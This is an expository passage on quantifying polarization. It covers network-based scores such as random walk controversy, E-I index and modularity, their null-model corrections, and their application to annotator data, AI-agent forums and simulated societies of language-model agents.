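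Researchers can detect such differences by asking which items seem alike. Suppose two annotators both give a 4 to each of three AI answers, A, B and C. The first attends to content and rates similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.9 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. The second attends to tone and gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for the same pairs. Their scores for the answers are identical, but the correlation between their similarity judgments is −0.68. For neural networks, researchers can make the same comparison using the distances between internal activations.

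This kind of measurement needs more data than a rating does, because comparing every pair among 20 items takes 190 comparisons, while one judgment from each rater is enough to show divergence. Oktar and colleagues cite research suggesting that common concepts, even those of familiar animals, each have between 10 and 30 variants in the population, and that people wrongly assume others share theirs. Some annotators who give the same rating for "helpfulness" may therefore mean different things by the word.

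Hidden differences matter when new evidence arrives, because the same evidence can push two sides further apart even when neither is irrational. For example, stars look the same size all year. People who believed the earth was at the center took this as confirmation, since the earth's distance from the stars would never change. People who believed the sun was at the center took it as proof that the stars were very far away.

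Oktar and colleagues see a similar risk in training on human feedback, which reduces divergence by rewarding a model for agreeing with people's judgments. This training may leave the model's representations very different from people's while removing the disagreements that would have revealed the difference. Detecting the difference requires items on which the two representations lead to different answers, as well as items on which the model already matches its annotators.

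## Observed social networks: scores based on who connects to whom

The indices in the earlier sections require data on each person's opinion or choice. On social media, researchers often can't observe opinions, but they can see who reposts, follows or answers whom. Network scores use these links to estimate segregation. Most scores find the groups from the links alone and assume that the groups hold different opinions.

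### From a network to a score

Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, use a procedure with three steps:

1. Build a network of everyone who posts about a topic, with a link between two people if they seem to agree.
2. Cut the network into two groups. A program called METIS looks for two large groups with as few links between them as possible.
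3. Measure how separate the two groups are.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a link. On Twitter, Garimella and colleagues got usable networks by linking users if one followed the other, or if there were at least two retweets between them, because a single retweet wasn't reliable. When they linked users who posted the same hashtags, web addresses or websites, the two groups overlapped even on very controversial topics.

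### The random walk controversy score

A random walk moves from person to person along randomly chosen links. The random walk controversy score (RWC) uses such walks to estimate how easily people on one side encounter the most prominent people on the other. The k people with the most links in each group count as influencers. A walk starts at a random person in one of the two groups, with each group equally likely, and ends when it reaches any influencer. For groups X and Y,

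RWC = P_XX × P_YY − P_XY × P_YX

P_XY is the probability that a walk started in X, given that it ended in Y. Every walk that ended in X started in either X or Y, so P_XX + P_YX = 1, and the formula simplifies to P_XX + P_YY − 1. The score is 1 if no walk changes sides and 0 if the side where a walk ends gives no information about where it started.

In an example network of eight people, influencer A is linked to persons 1, 2 and 3, and influencer B is linked to persons 4, 5 and 6. The only link between the two groups joins 3 and 4. A walk that starts at A ends immediately, and walks from 1 and 2 can only go to A. From 3, half the walks go to A and half to 4. From 4, half go to B and half return to 3. If h is the chance that a walk from 3 ends at A, then h = 1/2 + h/4, so h = 2/3. Averaged over the four starting points in A's group, the chance of ending at A is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3) / 4 = 11/12.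 The two groups are symmetric, so RWC = 11/12 + 11/12 − 1 = 0.83.

Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, define the probabilities the other way round, as the chance that a walk ends on a side given where it started. The two versions give the same score for symmetric networks like this one but can differ for others. If every walk from X stays in X and half the walks from Y cross over, the original version gives 0.67 and the later one 0.50.

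### The E-I index, modularity and boundary polarization

The E-I index compares the number of external links, E, which join the two groups, with the number of internal links, I:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of simulated societies, explains that a value of −1 means complete segregation. Salloum and colleagues print the index as E divided by I, but they give its range as −1 to 1, which fits only the formula above.

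The index is hard to interpret when the groups differ in size. If 90 percent of people are in one group and everyone forms links at random, 82 percent of links will be internal and the index will be about −0.64. An adaptive version corrects for this by comparing the share of possible links that exist within groups with the share that exist between groups. Its sign is reversed, so higher values mean more segregation.

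Modularity subtracts the share of internal links that chance would produce if everyone kept the same number of links:

Modularity = Σ (I_g / m − (d_g / 2m)²)

Here m is the total number of links, I_g is the number inside group g, and d_g is the sum of its members' link counts. If there are two groups with the same d_g, half the links would be expected to be internal by chance. Modularity is then the internal share of links minus one half, so it can't exceed 0.5. This equals the E-I index divided by −2.

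Boundary polarization looks only at people on the border between the groups. A person is on the boundary if they have a link to the other group and also a link to someone in their own group who has no outside links. Everyone else is internal. For each boundary person, d_I is the number of links to internal people and d_B the number of links to other boundary people:

Boundary polarization = average of d_I / (d_I + d_B) − 0.5

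The maximum is 0.5. The score is high when people on the border are mainly connected to the interior of a group.

The next table gives the scores for the eight-person network, and for the same groups after adding links between 1 and 5 and between 2 and 6.

| Score | One link between groups | Three links between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk controversy | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| E-I index | −0.71 | −0.33 |
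| Modularity | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Boundary polarization | 0 | 0 |

Boundary polarization is the same for both networks because every boundary person in them has one internal link and one boundary link. It measures how boundary people divide their links, regardless of how many there are. If person 3 were also linked to person 2, and person 4 to person 5, the first network's score would rise to 0.17.

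### The original validation on Twitter

Garimella and colleagues tested the random walk score on 20 Twitter topics from 2015. They picked ten they knew to be controversial, such as an Indian ban on beef, and ten that were not, such as Mother's Day. The random walk score separated the two sets better than the other measures in the test, while boundary polarization barely separated them on the retweet networks. Eight of the 20 topics had also been used to develop the measures, so only the other 12 were new data.

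Differences in network size and links per person can't explain the result. The random walk score tends to be higher in small networks and in networks with few links per person, so both differences should have raised the scores of the uncontroversial topics. Their retweet networks had a median of about 13,000 users, compared with about 47,000 for the controversial topics, and the published totals imply an average of 2.7 links per person, compared with 3.7.

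Networks from earlier research gave a less clear result.

| Network | Controversial according to earlier research | Random walk score |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2010 US elections | Yes | 0.77 |
| Twitter, gun control | Yes | 0.70 |
| Twitter, two Brazilian soccer teams | Yes | 0.67 |
| US political blogs | Yes | 0.42 |
| Karate club with 34 members | Yes | 0.11 |
| Facebook, a Brazilian university | No | 0.35 |
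| Twitter, two New York sports teams | No | 0.34 |

The karate club has the lowest score in the table, and Garimella and colleagues suggest that it may be too small for random walks. The same problem could affect annotation studies, many of which have only a few dozen participants. The political blogs are a standard example of a divided network, but they score only 0.07 higher than the university's Facebook network. The validation had no null model, so it couldn't show what score a network of the same size would get by chance.

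### Why random networks score high

Salloum and colleagues made that comparison with eight scores: the four above, adaptive versions of the random walk and E-I scores, one based on whether shortest paths concentrate on the links between groups, and one based on spreading opinions outward from influencers. They used 203 Twitter networks, 20 from Garimella and colleagues' study and the rest from the 2019 Finnish election. The average network had about 4,000 users and three links per user.

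They shuffled the links of each network in several ways. The loosest method kept only the number of users and links, and a stricter one, the configuration model, also kept each user's number of links. They then split each shuffled network into two groups again and recalculated the scores. All eight scores were often well above zero in the random networks, and sometimes higher than in the real ones.

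A network from a British election debate with the hashtag #leadersdebate had a random walk score of 0.57. Its shuffled versions averaged 0.27, so about half the score came from the network's size and the distribution of its links. A Finnish network with the hashtag #translaw scored 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. By raw score, #translaw is more polarized than #leadersdebate, even though it is less separated than chance would produce.

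This happens partly because the cutting program always returns two groups, whether or not the network has any. Suppose 100 people stand in a ring, each linked to the two people beside them. Cutting the ring in half breaks only two of its 100 links. The E-I index is −0.96 and modularity is 0.48, close to its maximum for two groups, although no point on the ring is a natural border. With more links per person, it becomes harder to find a cut that breaks few of them. If all 100 people were linked to one another, any split into equal halves would give an E-I index of about 0.01. In Salloum and colleagues' simulations, boundary polarization reached zero in random networks only at five to six links per person, and the shortest-path score only at about ten.

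Hubs, people with very many links, cause a separate problem for random walks. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin to decide which of two celebrities to retweet, and ten of them also retweet the other one. The cut puts each celebrity together with half the people. If the celebrities are the only influencers, nearly every walk ends after one step at the celebrity on its own side. The score is 0.90, although nobody in the network has an opinion.

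### Subtracting the score of a null model

Salloum and colleagues propose a simple correction. They shuffle each network many times with the configuration model and subtract the average score of the shuffled versions:

Normalized score = observed score − average score of shuffled networks

This gives 0.30 for #leadersdebate and −0.06 for #translaw, reversing their order. The coin-tossing example would score close to 0 because, if duplicate links aren't allowed, there is almost no other way to arrange its links without changing how many each person has. A second version divides the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores to show how unusual the observed score is. The researchers used 500 shuffles per network.

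The correction was tested by checking how well each score identified the networks that people had labeled as polarized, using a Gini coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Before normalization, the coefficients ranged from 0.20 to 0.53, with 0.34 for the random walk score. Normalization raised them by 38 to 220 percent of their original values, depending on the score. Every normalized score did better than the best unnormalized score, and the two versions of the E-I index, the simplest scores in the test, were among the best.

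The labels have some weaknesses. A researcher labeled the 183 Finnish networks by reading samples of tweets and looking for signs such as hostility between sides. This was done before the main analysis, but it involved splitting each network in two and reading tweets by the best-connected users in each group, so the labels weren't fully independent of the network's structure. Any network with "election" in a hashtag also counted as polarized. But these problems would have affected the scores both before and after normalization, so they are unlikely to explain an improvement in all eight.

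Normalized scores have no natural scale, and it is hard to say what counts as moderate polarization. Salloum and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers who need an interpretable number report the raw score next to its average in random networks.

### Does the random walk score depend on network size?

In *The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media* (2017), Garimella, Gionis and De Francisci Morales followed four American controversies on Twitter from 2011 to 2016, including gun control and abortion. They found higher random walk scores on days when more people took part, and wrote that the score's expected value does not depend on the number of people in the network.

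Salloum and colleagues show that the score depends on network size when the number of influencers is fixed. With ten influencers on each side, the score fell as they made random networks larger while keeping the same number of links per person. This is probably because a walk in a larger network takes longer to reach an influencer and has more chances to change sides. The adaptive version avoids this by treating 1 percent of each group as influencers.

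The mistake doesn't necessarily overturn the earlier finding. Larger networks should have lower scores, but the scores rose on busy days. The researchers had also identified the two sides once, from all the retweets about a topic, so new groups couldn't appear by chance in the daily networks. On uncontroversial topics, such as American football, the score stayed low even on busy days. But busy days may have bigger hubs, which raise the score, and the researchers can't rule out this explanation without a null model.

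The size effect could mislead a platform testing a new feature. If the feature made more users active, the score could fall even though users had become more divided.

### Building a network from annotators' answers

Annotators don't follow or repost one another, so researchers have to build the network by linking annotators who give similar answers. No published study seems to have calculated a random walk or boundary score for such a network. Any argument for doing so therefore has to rely on survey research and worked examples.

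Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, built a network from the 2016 American National Election Study. They rescaled the answers to eight political questions to run from −1 to 1, and defined the similarity of two people as

Similarity = number of questions − sum of the differences between their answers

Two people who answer all eight questions identically have a similarity of 8. The researchers started with a high similarity cutoff for linking two people and lowered it until at least 80 percent of people belonged to one connected network. At a cutoff of 7, the network contained 2,714 of the 3,081 people and 50,143 links.

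They then used an algorithm that removes the links most likely to be bridges until the network falls apart. It first separated 41 people from the other 2,673, which wasn't useful, so they ran it again on the larger part. Removing only 190 more links split that part into a group of 1,818, mostly Democrats, and a group of 855, mostly Republicans. The match with party is evidence that the groups are meaningful, since party wasn't one of the eight questions. The small number of links between the groups is weaker evidence of a deep division. At a cutoff of 7, two people can differ by only one point in total across all the questions and still be linked, and a single step on a three-point question is already one point. The network therefore leaves out most of the partial agreement between the parties, as well as the 367 people whose answers resembled those of too few others.

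A small example shows how much the cutoff matters. Thirty annotators compare ten pairs of AI answers. Ten always choose the first answer, ten always choose the second, and ten choose the first answer on the same five pairs and the second on the rest. The middle group agrees with each of the others half the time. Taking the first ten annotators as one side and the other 20 as the other side gives these results:

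| Agreement needed for a link | Links | E-I index |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 135 | −1.00 |
| At least 50 percent | 335 | −0.40 |
| None | 435 | −0.08 |

The annotators and their answers are the same in every row, but the result ranges from complete segregation to almost none.

Preference datasets add another difficulty, because two annotators may have judged few of the same items. Two annotators who choose by coin toss agree on at least four of five shared items 19 percent of the time, but on at least 40 of 50 less than once in 80,000 cases. Linking annotators whenever their agreement reaches a fixed cutoff therefore creates many accidental links between those who share few items, and the network may partly reflect who worked on which batch.

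Shuffling the links doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 100 annotators' opinions are spread evenly from one extreme to the other, and each annotator is linked to the two nearest people on each side. Cutting this chain in the middle breaks only three of 197 links, which gives an E-I index of −0.97. A shuffled network would connect people from all over the scale, so splitting it in half would break many more links, and the chain would still look polarized after normalization. But the chain has no camps, and its score comes from the rule that links similar people.

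A simulation by Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, uses the same rule, connecting each of 50 agents to the five others whose opinions are closest to its original position. In one setting modularity was 0.763, and it was still 0.336 after shuffling. The researchers attribute the agents' clustering to the linking rule and not to the network's starting structure.

For annotators, a better null model would randomly shuffle each item's answers among the people who judged it, then rebuild the network. Each item would keep its split of votes, and each annotator would keep the same items. This would account for the cutoff and for uneven overlap between annotators. It would still not distinguish camps from a smooth range of opinions, because both make answers to one item predict answers to another.

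Annotation researchers already use agreement between people for other purposes. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents software that estimates each annotator's reliability from a network whose links represent agreement between annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by agreement so that a model can learn several perspectives, but researchers choose the number of groups in advance, so the result isn't evidence that this many groups exist. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) studies a system in which users rate notes that add context to posts. The study compares people by their past ratings and counts a rater as similar to a note's writer if their similarity is above 0.136, and as opposite if it is below −0.097. It classes everyone in between as a "general rater", so it doesn't force every person onto one of two sides.

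It may be better not to build a network. Dinkelberg and colleagues found that a standard clustering method applied directly to the survey answers gave results consistent with the network's. When there are only two options to choose from, Faliszewski and colleagues' pairwise index uses the differences between annotators without a cutoff or a division into two groups.

### Identical AI copies

If some of the annotators are copies of one AI model and give identical answers, they are all linked to one another at any cutoff. Ten copies add 45 internal links, and 100 copies add 4,950. Suppose 90 people have 135 links among themselves, 60 of which cross between two groups, giving an E-I index of −0.11. Adding 100 copies that share no links with the people, and assigning them all to either group, changes the index to −0.98, although the people are no more segregated than before.

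The copies also distort the random walk score. Each of 100 copies has 99 links, far more than a typical person in this example, so the copies would replace the influencers on their side. Shuffling the links would make the distortion worse, because it would scatter the copies' links and make the real network look even more divided by comparison. Merging identical copies into one member before building the network avoids the problem. Copies that run at a high temperature may answer differently and form a looser cluster, but they still agree because they share a model.

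### A platform populated by AI agents

Researchers can observe links between AI agents on Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in January 2026. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, built a network of 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links from replies on the forum. Modularity was substantially higher than in shuffled networks where each account kept its number of links, so the accounts form more distinct communities than chance would produce. The communities were also more equal in size than those in the shuffled networks.

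*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Moltbook's first 12 days and reports very different modularity values depending on how the network is built.

| What counts as a link | Accounts | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Posting in the same subforum, best-connected accounts only | 100 | 0.39 |
| Posting in the same subforum, strongest 10 percent of links | 9,999 | 0.65 |
| Posting in the same subforum, without large subforums | 804 | 0.90 |
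| Commenting on another account's post | 14,067 | 0.30 |

The values for the two largest networks use a setting that favors smaller communities, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The highest value also results largely from how the network was constructed. Everyone who posts in a subforum is linked to everyone else who posts there, and 88 percent of the accounts that posted did so in only one subforum. Without the large subforums that most accounts share, each small subforum becomes a tight cluster.

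The published figures also allow an estimate of the E-I index for the two largest networks. In the network of shared subforums, 35 percent of links run between communities, which gives −0.30. In the comment network, 70 percent do, which gives 0.39. Neither value can be compared with one from a two-sided Twitter debate, because the networks have 79 and 56 communities, and with that many, most links would run between communities even if they formed at random. Price and colleagues give no random baseline for these figures.

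One of the clusters they found, which resembles the case of identical copies, consists of 14 accounts that promote the same cryptocurrency, post in the same few subforums, and nearly all have links to one another. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that 34 percent of messages on the platform in the first three and a half days were exact copies of viral templates. A network built from similar messages would link these accounts even if they had never interacted.

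None of the three studies shows that Moltbook's agents are polarized. Accounts can cluster because they discuss the same subject, and a comment may express either agreement or criticism. The platform's verification was also weak, so it is unclear how many accounts people were operating. There seems to be no published random walk or boundary score for Moltbook or a similar platform. Calculating one would require links that signal agreement, such as upvotes, but Moltbook's public data include the number of votes, not who cast them.

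## Controlled simulations of AI agent societies

Researchers who study Moltbook can see who replies to whom, but they have to guess the agents' opinions. In a simulation, they can record both and run the same society again with one thing changed. They can then check which polarization indices respond and whether those indices move in the same direction.

### The TraitMix experiments

Bin Tareaf's experimental design, TraitMix, varies the agents' personalities. It covers 991 runs on six language models, and all but three have 100 agents. Each agent has a level between 0 and 1 on each of five traits: Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism. A prompt describes these levels in words. In each of 30 rounds, about 40 percent of the agents read a feed of up to ten posts and choose one action, such as posting, replying, following someone or doing nothing. The feed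 favors popular and recent posts, and posts by authors with similar opinions. Every five rounds, all agents privately report their opinions on gun control and immigration, on a scale from −3 to +3.

Bin Tareaf treats variance, extremity (the average distance from 0) and Sarle's coefficient, an index of two-peakedness, as measures of dispersion. The measures of segregation are:

- assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of connected agents;
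- echo-chamber closure, which is the E-I index with its sign reversed, so that it equals 1 when every tie joins agents on the same side of neutral;
- the cross-cutting rate, the share of replies between agents on opposite sides.

To test the effect of variety, Bin Tareaf kept the average of every trait at 0.5 and changed only how much the agents differed. The standard deviation of each trait was 0.05 in the homogeneous societies, 0.15 in the baseline and 0.25 in the diverse societies. Another set of societies used the averages and spreads from a personality survey of 320,128 people. The table gives the results for the main model, Llama-3.1-8B. The lower rows show differences from the baseline, and an asterisk marks those still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

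| Society | Variance | Extremity | Cross-cutting rate | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.263 | 1.296 | 0.165 | 0.361 |
| Homogeneous | −0.772* | −0.116* | −0.123* | +0.313* |
| Diverse | +0.318* | +0.096 | +0.018 | −0.056 |
| Human-calibrated | −0.781* | +0.332* | −0.137* | +0.466* |

The homogeneous societies had 61 percent less variance than the baseline, but their agents replied across the divide 75 percent less often. Similar personalities therefore appear to reduce polarization if only variance is measured, but to increase it if only closure is measured. Across the 24 runs of the homogeneous, diverse and matching medium-variety societies, the actual spread of the traits correlated with variance at 0.97 and with closure at −0.81.

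Diverse societies clearly had more dispersed opinions than the baseline, but their lower segregation was not statistically significant. The lower segregation was more visible when Bin Tareaf repeated the experiment with six political topics, where closure fell by 0.144 and the cross-cutting rate rose by 0.058. Agents in the human-calibrated societies agreed more than those in the baseline, but on a position further from neutral, so variance and extremity belong in separate families of measures.

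### How much segregation chance would produce

Closure rises mechanically as a society converges on one side, just as the E-I index suggests segregation under random links when one group is much larger. Bin Tareaf acknowledges this and never interprets closure without variance. The published counts allow a more direct check. Closure is the share of ties within a side minus the share across sides. If ties had nothing to do with opinions, the share across sides would equal d, the share of all pairs of agents who are on opposite sides. Therefore

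Closure expected by chance = (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

| Society | Pairs on opposite sides | Closure expected by chance | Reported closure | Cross-cutting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.6% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 18.0% |
| Homogeneous | 14.5% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 6.3% |
| Diverse | 34.8% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 19.8% |
| High Agreeableness | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 4.5% |
| High Neuroticism | 25.8% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 20.4% |

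In all five societies, the reported closure is almost exactly what random ties would give, or slightly less, so closure here shows how lopsided opinions are and almost nothing about who follows whom. Small differences mean little because the counts of pairs and replies come from separate runs.

Assortativity averaged −0.022 across all runs on the main model, and no change of personality moved it by more than 0.024. This near-zero result may be accurate, although Bin Tareaf reports assortativity as a measure that failed. Assortativity corrects for lopsided opinions, and there was probably no clustering of ties to detect. The starting network was unrelated to opinions, and 30 rounds of following and unfollowing may not have been enough to change that.

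If agents replied to one another at random, the cross-cutting rate would be close to the share of pairs on opposite sides. The actual rate was roughly three fifths of that in the baseline and diverse societies, two fifths in the homogeneous ones and one fifth in those with high Agreeableness. So agreeable agents did avoid replying to opponents, and homogeneous societies were somewhat more segregated than the baseline even after accounting for their having fewer opponents. Diverse societies were no less segregated than the baseline by this standard.

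The feed accounts for part of the gap. When Bin Tareaf stopped it from favoring authors with similar opinions, the baseline's cross-cutting rate rose from 0.165 to 0.306, about what random replies would produce. The differences between societies mostly remained, with 33 of 36 effects keeping their sign. Bin Tareaf concludes that the feed did not create the segregation, which is a fair conclusion about those differences but not about the overall level of segregation.

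The opinion survey also influenced the agents, because its prompt reminded them of their previous answer and told them the average opinion in their feed. Without this information, 29 of 36 effects kept their sign, and the main effects of homogeneous personalities and high Agreeableness remained. But low Agreeableness, which had lowered variance by 0.207, now raised it by 0.498. Researchers who use such prompts to keep agents consistent may therefore be changing the opinions they want to measure.

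### What other models reproduced

Bin Tareaf included a model only if it reliably expressed the assigned personalities on a 120-item questionnaire. Qwen2.5-3B failed because its Agreeableness scores did not follow the intended order closely enough. Llama-3.2-3B's scores followed the intended order but barely differed between the lowest and highest settings. Bin Tareaf added the rule that excluded Llama-3.2-3B after seeing its results, and discloses that the exclusion removes a model that seemed to contradict one of the main findings.

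The effect of Openness on the variance of opinions depended on how agreeable the agents were. Among disagreeable agents, raising average Openness from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the variance from 0.53 to 1.38. Among agreeable agents, the same change reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44. The pattern appeared in three of the four admitted models, although in the main model its significance depends on a few of the nine combinations tested. Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of it.

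The effect of variety is less consistent across the three models Bin Tareaf tested. The correlation between the spread of personalities and the variance of opinions was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.75 in Qwen2.5-14B and −0.33 in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was not statistically significant. In Qwen2.5-14B, the cross-cutting rate was below the baseline of 0.224 in both the homogeneous societies (0.167) and the diverse ones (0.190). The evidence that variety raises dispersion therefore comes from two models, and the evidence that it lowers segregation comes mainly from one.

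Results also depend on the topic. Personality affected opinions in similar ways on five of the six topics, but opinions on immigration hardly changed. A study of immigration alone would have shown much weaker effects than a study of gun control.

### A neutral topic to detect response style

A prompt that describes an extreme personality could make an agent answer every question more emphatically, which would raise any polarization index even if the agent's political views had not changed. To check for this, Bin Tareaf also asked the agents whether pineapple belongs on pizza. If a personality prompt affects only how agents use the scale, their answers about pizza should spread out along with their political answers.

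In Qwen2.5-14B, societies that gave more varied answers about pizza also tended to give more extreme answers about politics. The correlation between the variance of the pizza answers and the extremity of the political answers was 0.367 across 129 runs. In Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.061 across 258 runs, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The pizza question, which serves as a control, helps explain a failed replication. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising any of the five traits made political opinions more extreme. In Qwen2.5-14B, raising four of the five made them less extreme, and across all ten single-trait changes the two models agreed on direction only four times. Without the control, this would look like a real difference in how the two models' societies polarize. Bin Tareaf concludes that extremity isn't a trustworthy measure in Qwen2.5-14B because response style contaminates it.

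The evidence for contamination is good, but it doesn't prove that response style caused the whole reversal. A correlation of 0.367 accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in extremity. The control also compares variance on the neutral topic with extremity on the political ones, as Bin Tareaf points out. Measuring extremity on all the topics would make the comparison closer and let researchers subtract the change on the neutral topic from the change on the political ones. Even so, the control requires only one extra question per survey round. Annotation studies could do the same by including a few items on which nobody should have strong views.

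Comparing agents with people reveals response styles shared by all agents that run on the same model. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, people chose an end of the scale for 27 percent of their answers, while GPT-5.4-mini did so for 2.4 percent. If a model halved every answer's distance from neutral, extremity would fall by half and variance by three quarters, but the agents' relative positions would not change.

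Models can also lean toward one answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that in English they tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreement or disagreement. A similar bias on a numerical scale would push most agents to the same side and raise closure without changing any ties. TraitMix words each topic in only one direction, so it can't detect this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a companion audit, uses pairs of scales worded in opposite directions and averages the answers, which shows whether a model agrees or disagrees regardless of content.

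### Consensus or a built-in answer

Agents in a society may agree because they persuaded one another, or because they all run on a model that already had an answer. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, separates these explanations by starting the same discussion from different average opinions. In a simple model of the process,

Final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × built-in answer

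If κ is 0, the agents only average their views, so a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher. If κ is 1, every group ends at the built-in answer wherever it started. The slope of the final average against the starting average is therefore 1 − κ, and the average shifts by κ × (built-in answer − starting average).

For example, Yang had groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents discuss whether the Earth is flat, rating their opinions from 0 to 100. The slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1. The model's answer when asked alone was about 2, and the groups' average opinion started at 48. The formula predicts a shift of −46, and the actual shift was −46.2.

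A researcher needs both the shift and the slope. If the built-in answer were also 48, the shift would be zero even if the agents ignored one another completely, and a researcher could detect this only from the slope.

The next table shows the average shifts in points. The top row covers remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food.

| Claim | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
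|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four debatable claims | −0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, all four models averaged their agents' views, with slopes near 1 and shifts near 0. On settled facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 returned to their built-in answers, DeepSeek partly did, and Gemini kept averaging.

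Yang counts a result as an artifact if the 95 percent confidence interval for the shift excludes zero, but the published figures don't consistently fit this rule. DeepSeek's shift on vaccines is −6.5 ± 1.8, yet Yang describes the model as averaging on that claim. At least ten of the 16 intervals for debatable claims also exclude zero, though none of those shifts exceeds 1.5 points, so the size of a shift is a better guide than its statistical significance.

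The end of the scale could also explain a fall toward 0, since opinions can't go any lower. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose answers lie between the ends of the scale: the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71), of the human body that is water (60) and of the air that is oxygen (21). Some groups started at 15 and others at 90. In the table, a slope of 0 means that every group ended at the built-in answer.

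| Model | Water on Earth | Water in the body | Oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Groups of Qwen agents that started at 15 rose to about 71, and those that started at 90 fell to about 71, which a limit at the end of the scale cannot explain. Yang uses these results to reinterpret a 2023 study in which Chuang and colleagues attributed consensus among agents to an inherent bias toward accuracy. According to Yang, that bias explains agreement on settled facts in some models, but agreement on debatable claims comes from averaging.

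Gemini's groups passed the test on the flat Earth topic because they stayed close to their starting views, however wrong those were. Passing shows that the agents' starting views determined the outcome, but it doesn't show that people would behave the same way.

### Why default agents rarely split

Yang also tested whether agents polarize without instructions to do so. Two communities of agents started far apart, one with low opinion scores and one with high, and the agents then interacted. Yang divided the final gap between the communities by the initial gap. Across five models, this ratio was 0.38 to 0.55 for default agents and 1.02 to 1.09 for agents whose prompts gave them a confirmation bias. If the communities had started at 20 and 80, default agents would have ended 23 to 33 points apart and biased agents 61 to 65.

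Even the biased agents hardly moved apart, so the prompt produced a split that persisted but did not grow. In a separate test, Yang exposed a strongly opinionated agent to a hostile neighbor. In all five models, the agent either moved toward the neighbor or stayed where it was.

Whether default agents also overcome an existing disagreement depends on how they communicate. When six agents argued in free text instead of exchanging numbers, the final spread of opinions was 3.0 points for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-5.5, but between 59 and 76 for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. DeepSeek had moved furthest of all the models toward a single neighbor's number, yet it barely responded to a group's written arguments. Across 16 models, those that moved more toward a group in free text tended to end with less spread (a correlation of −0.70). Researchers who want to predict how a society will behave should therefore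 measure influence in the form of conversation its agents will use.

In one TraitMix run with high Neuroticism, the agents stayed split on gun control, ending 51 to 49. This is compatible with Yang's result, because the personality prompt is also an instruction, though not one about politics.

In some simulations, the division comes from a formula and not from the language models. Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025), in *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, have language models write and judge messages, but a numerical rule updates the population's opinions. An agent responds to a neighbor only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold, μ. As printed, the rule is

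New opinion = old opinion + μ × (old opinion − neighbor's opinion)

The printed formula moves the agent away from its neighbor. With μ = 0.3, an agent at 0.2 whose neighbor is at 0 moves to 0.26. The usual rule has the opposite sign and brings the two closer. Qasmi and colleagues found that variance, their only measure of polarization, rose more at higher thresholds. If their code matches the printed formula, the formula alone would produce this result.

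Researchers also use formulas to prevent agreement. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ScioMind* that simulated agents often converge too quickly on neutral or consensual positions. They therefore anchor each agent to its memories, more strongly for some personalities. This preserves disagreement, but its persistence is then an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding.

### Two peaks that remain as opinions converge

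Sarle's coefficient can stay high while a society reaches consensus. Suppose half the agents are at 40 and half at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each round halves every agent's distance from 50. After ten rounds, the camps are at 49.99 and 50.01. The variance has fallen from 100 to about 0.0001, but the coefficient is still 1, its maximum.

The coefficient depends on a distribution's shape, not its width, because skewness and kurtosis measure distances from the mean in units of the standard deviation. If every distance from the mean halves, the standard deviation also halves, and the coefficient stays the same.

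Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, prove a more general result for the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with the average of their neighbors' opinions. With minor exceptions, everyone in a connected network eventually agrees, so the variance goes to zero. Differences between close neighbors disappear quickly, while those between large, weakly linked communities last longest. The remaining differences therefore take on the shape of the slowest-fading pattern, which depends on the network and not on people's initial opinions, and Sarle's coefficient settles at the value for that shape.

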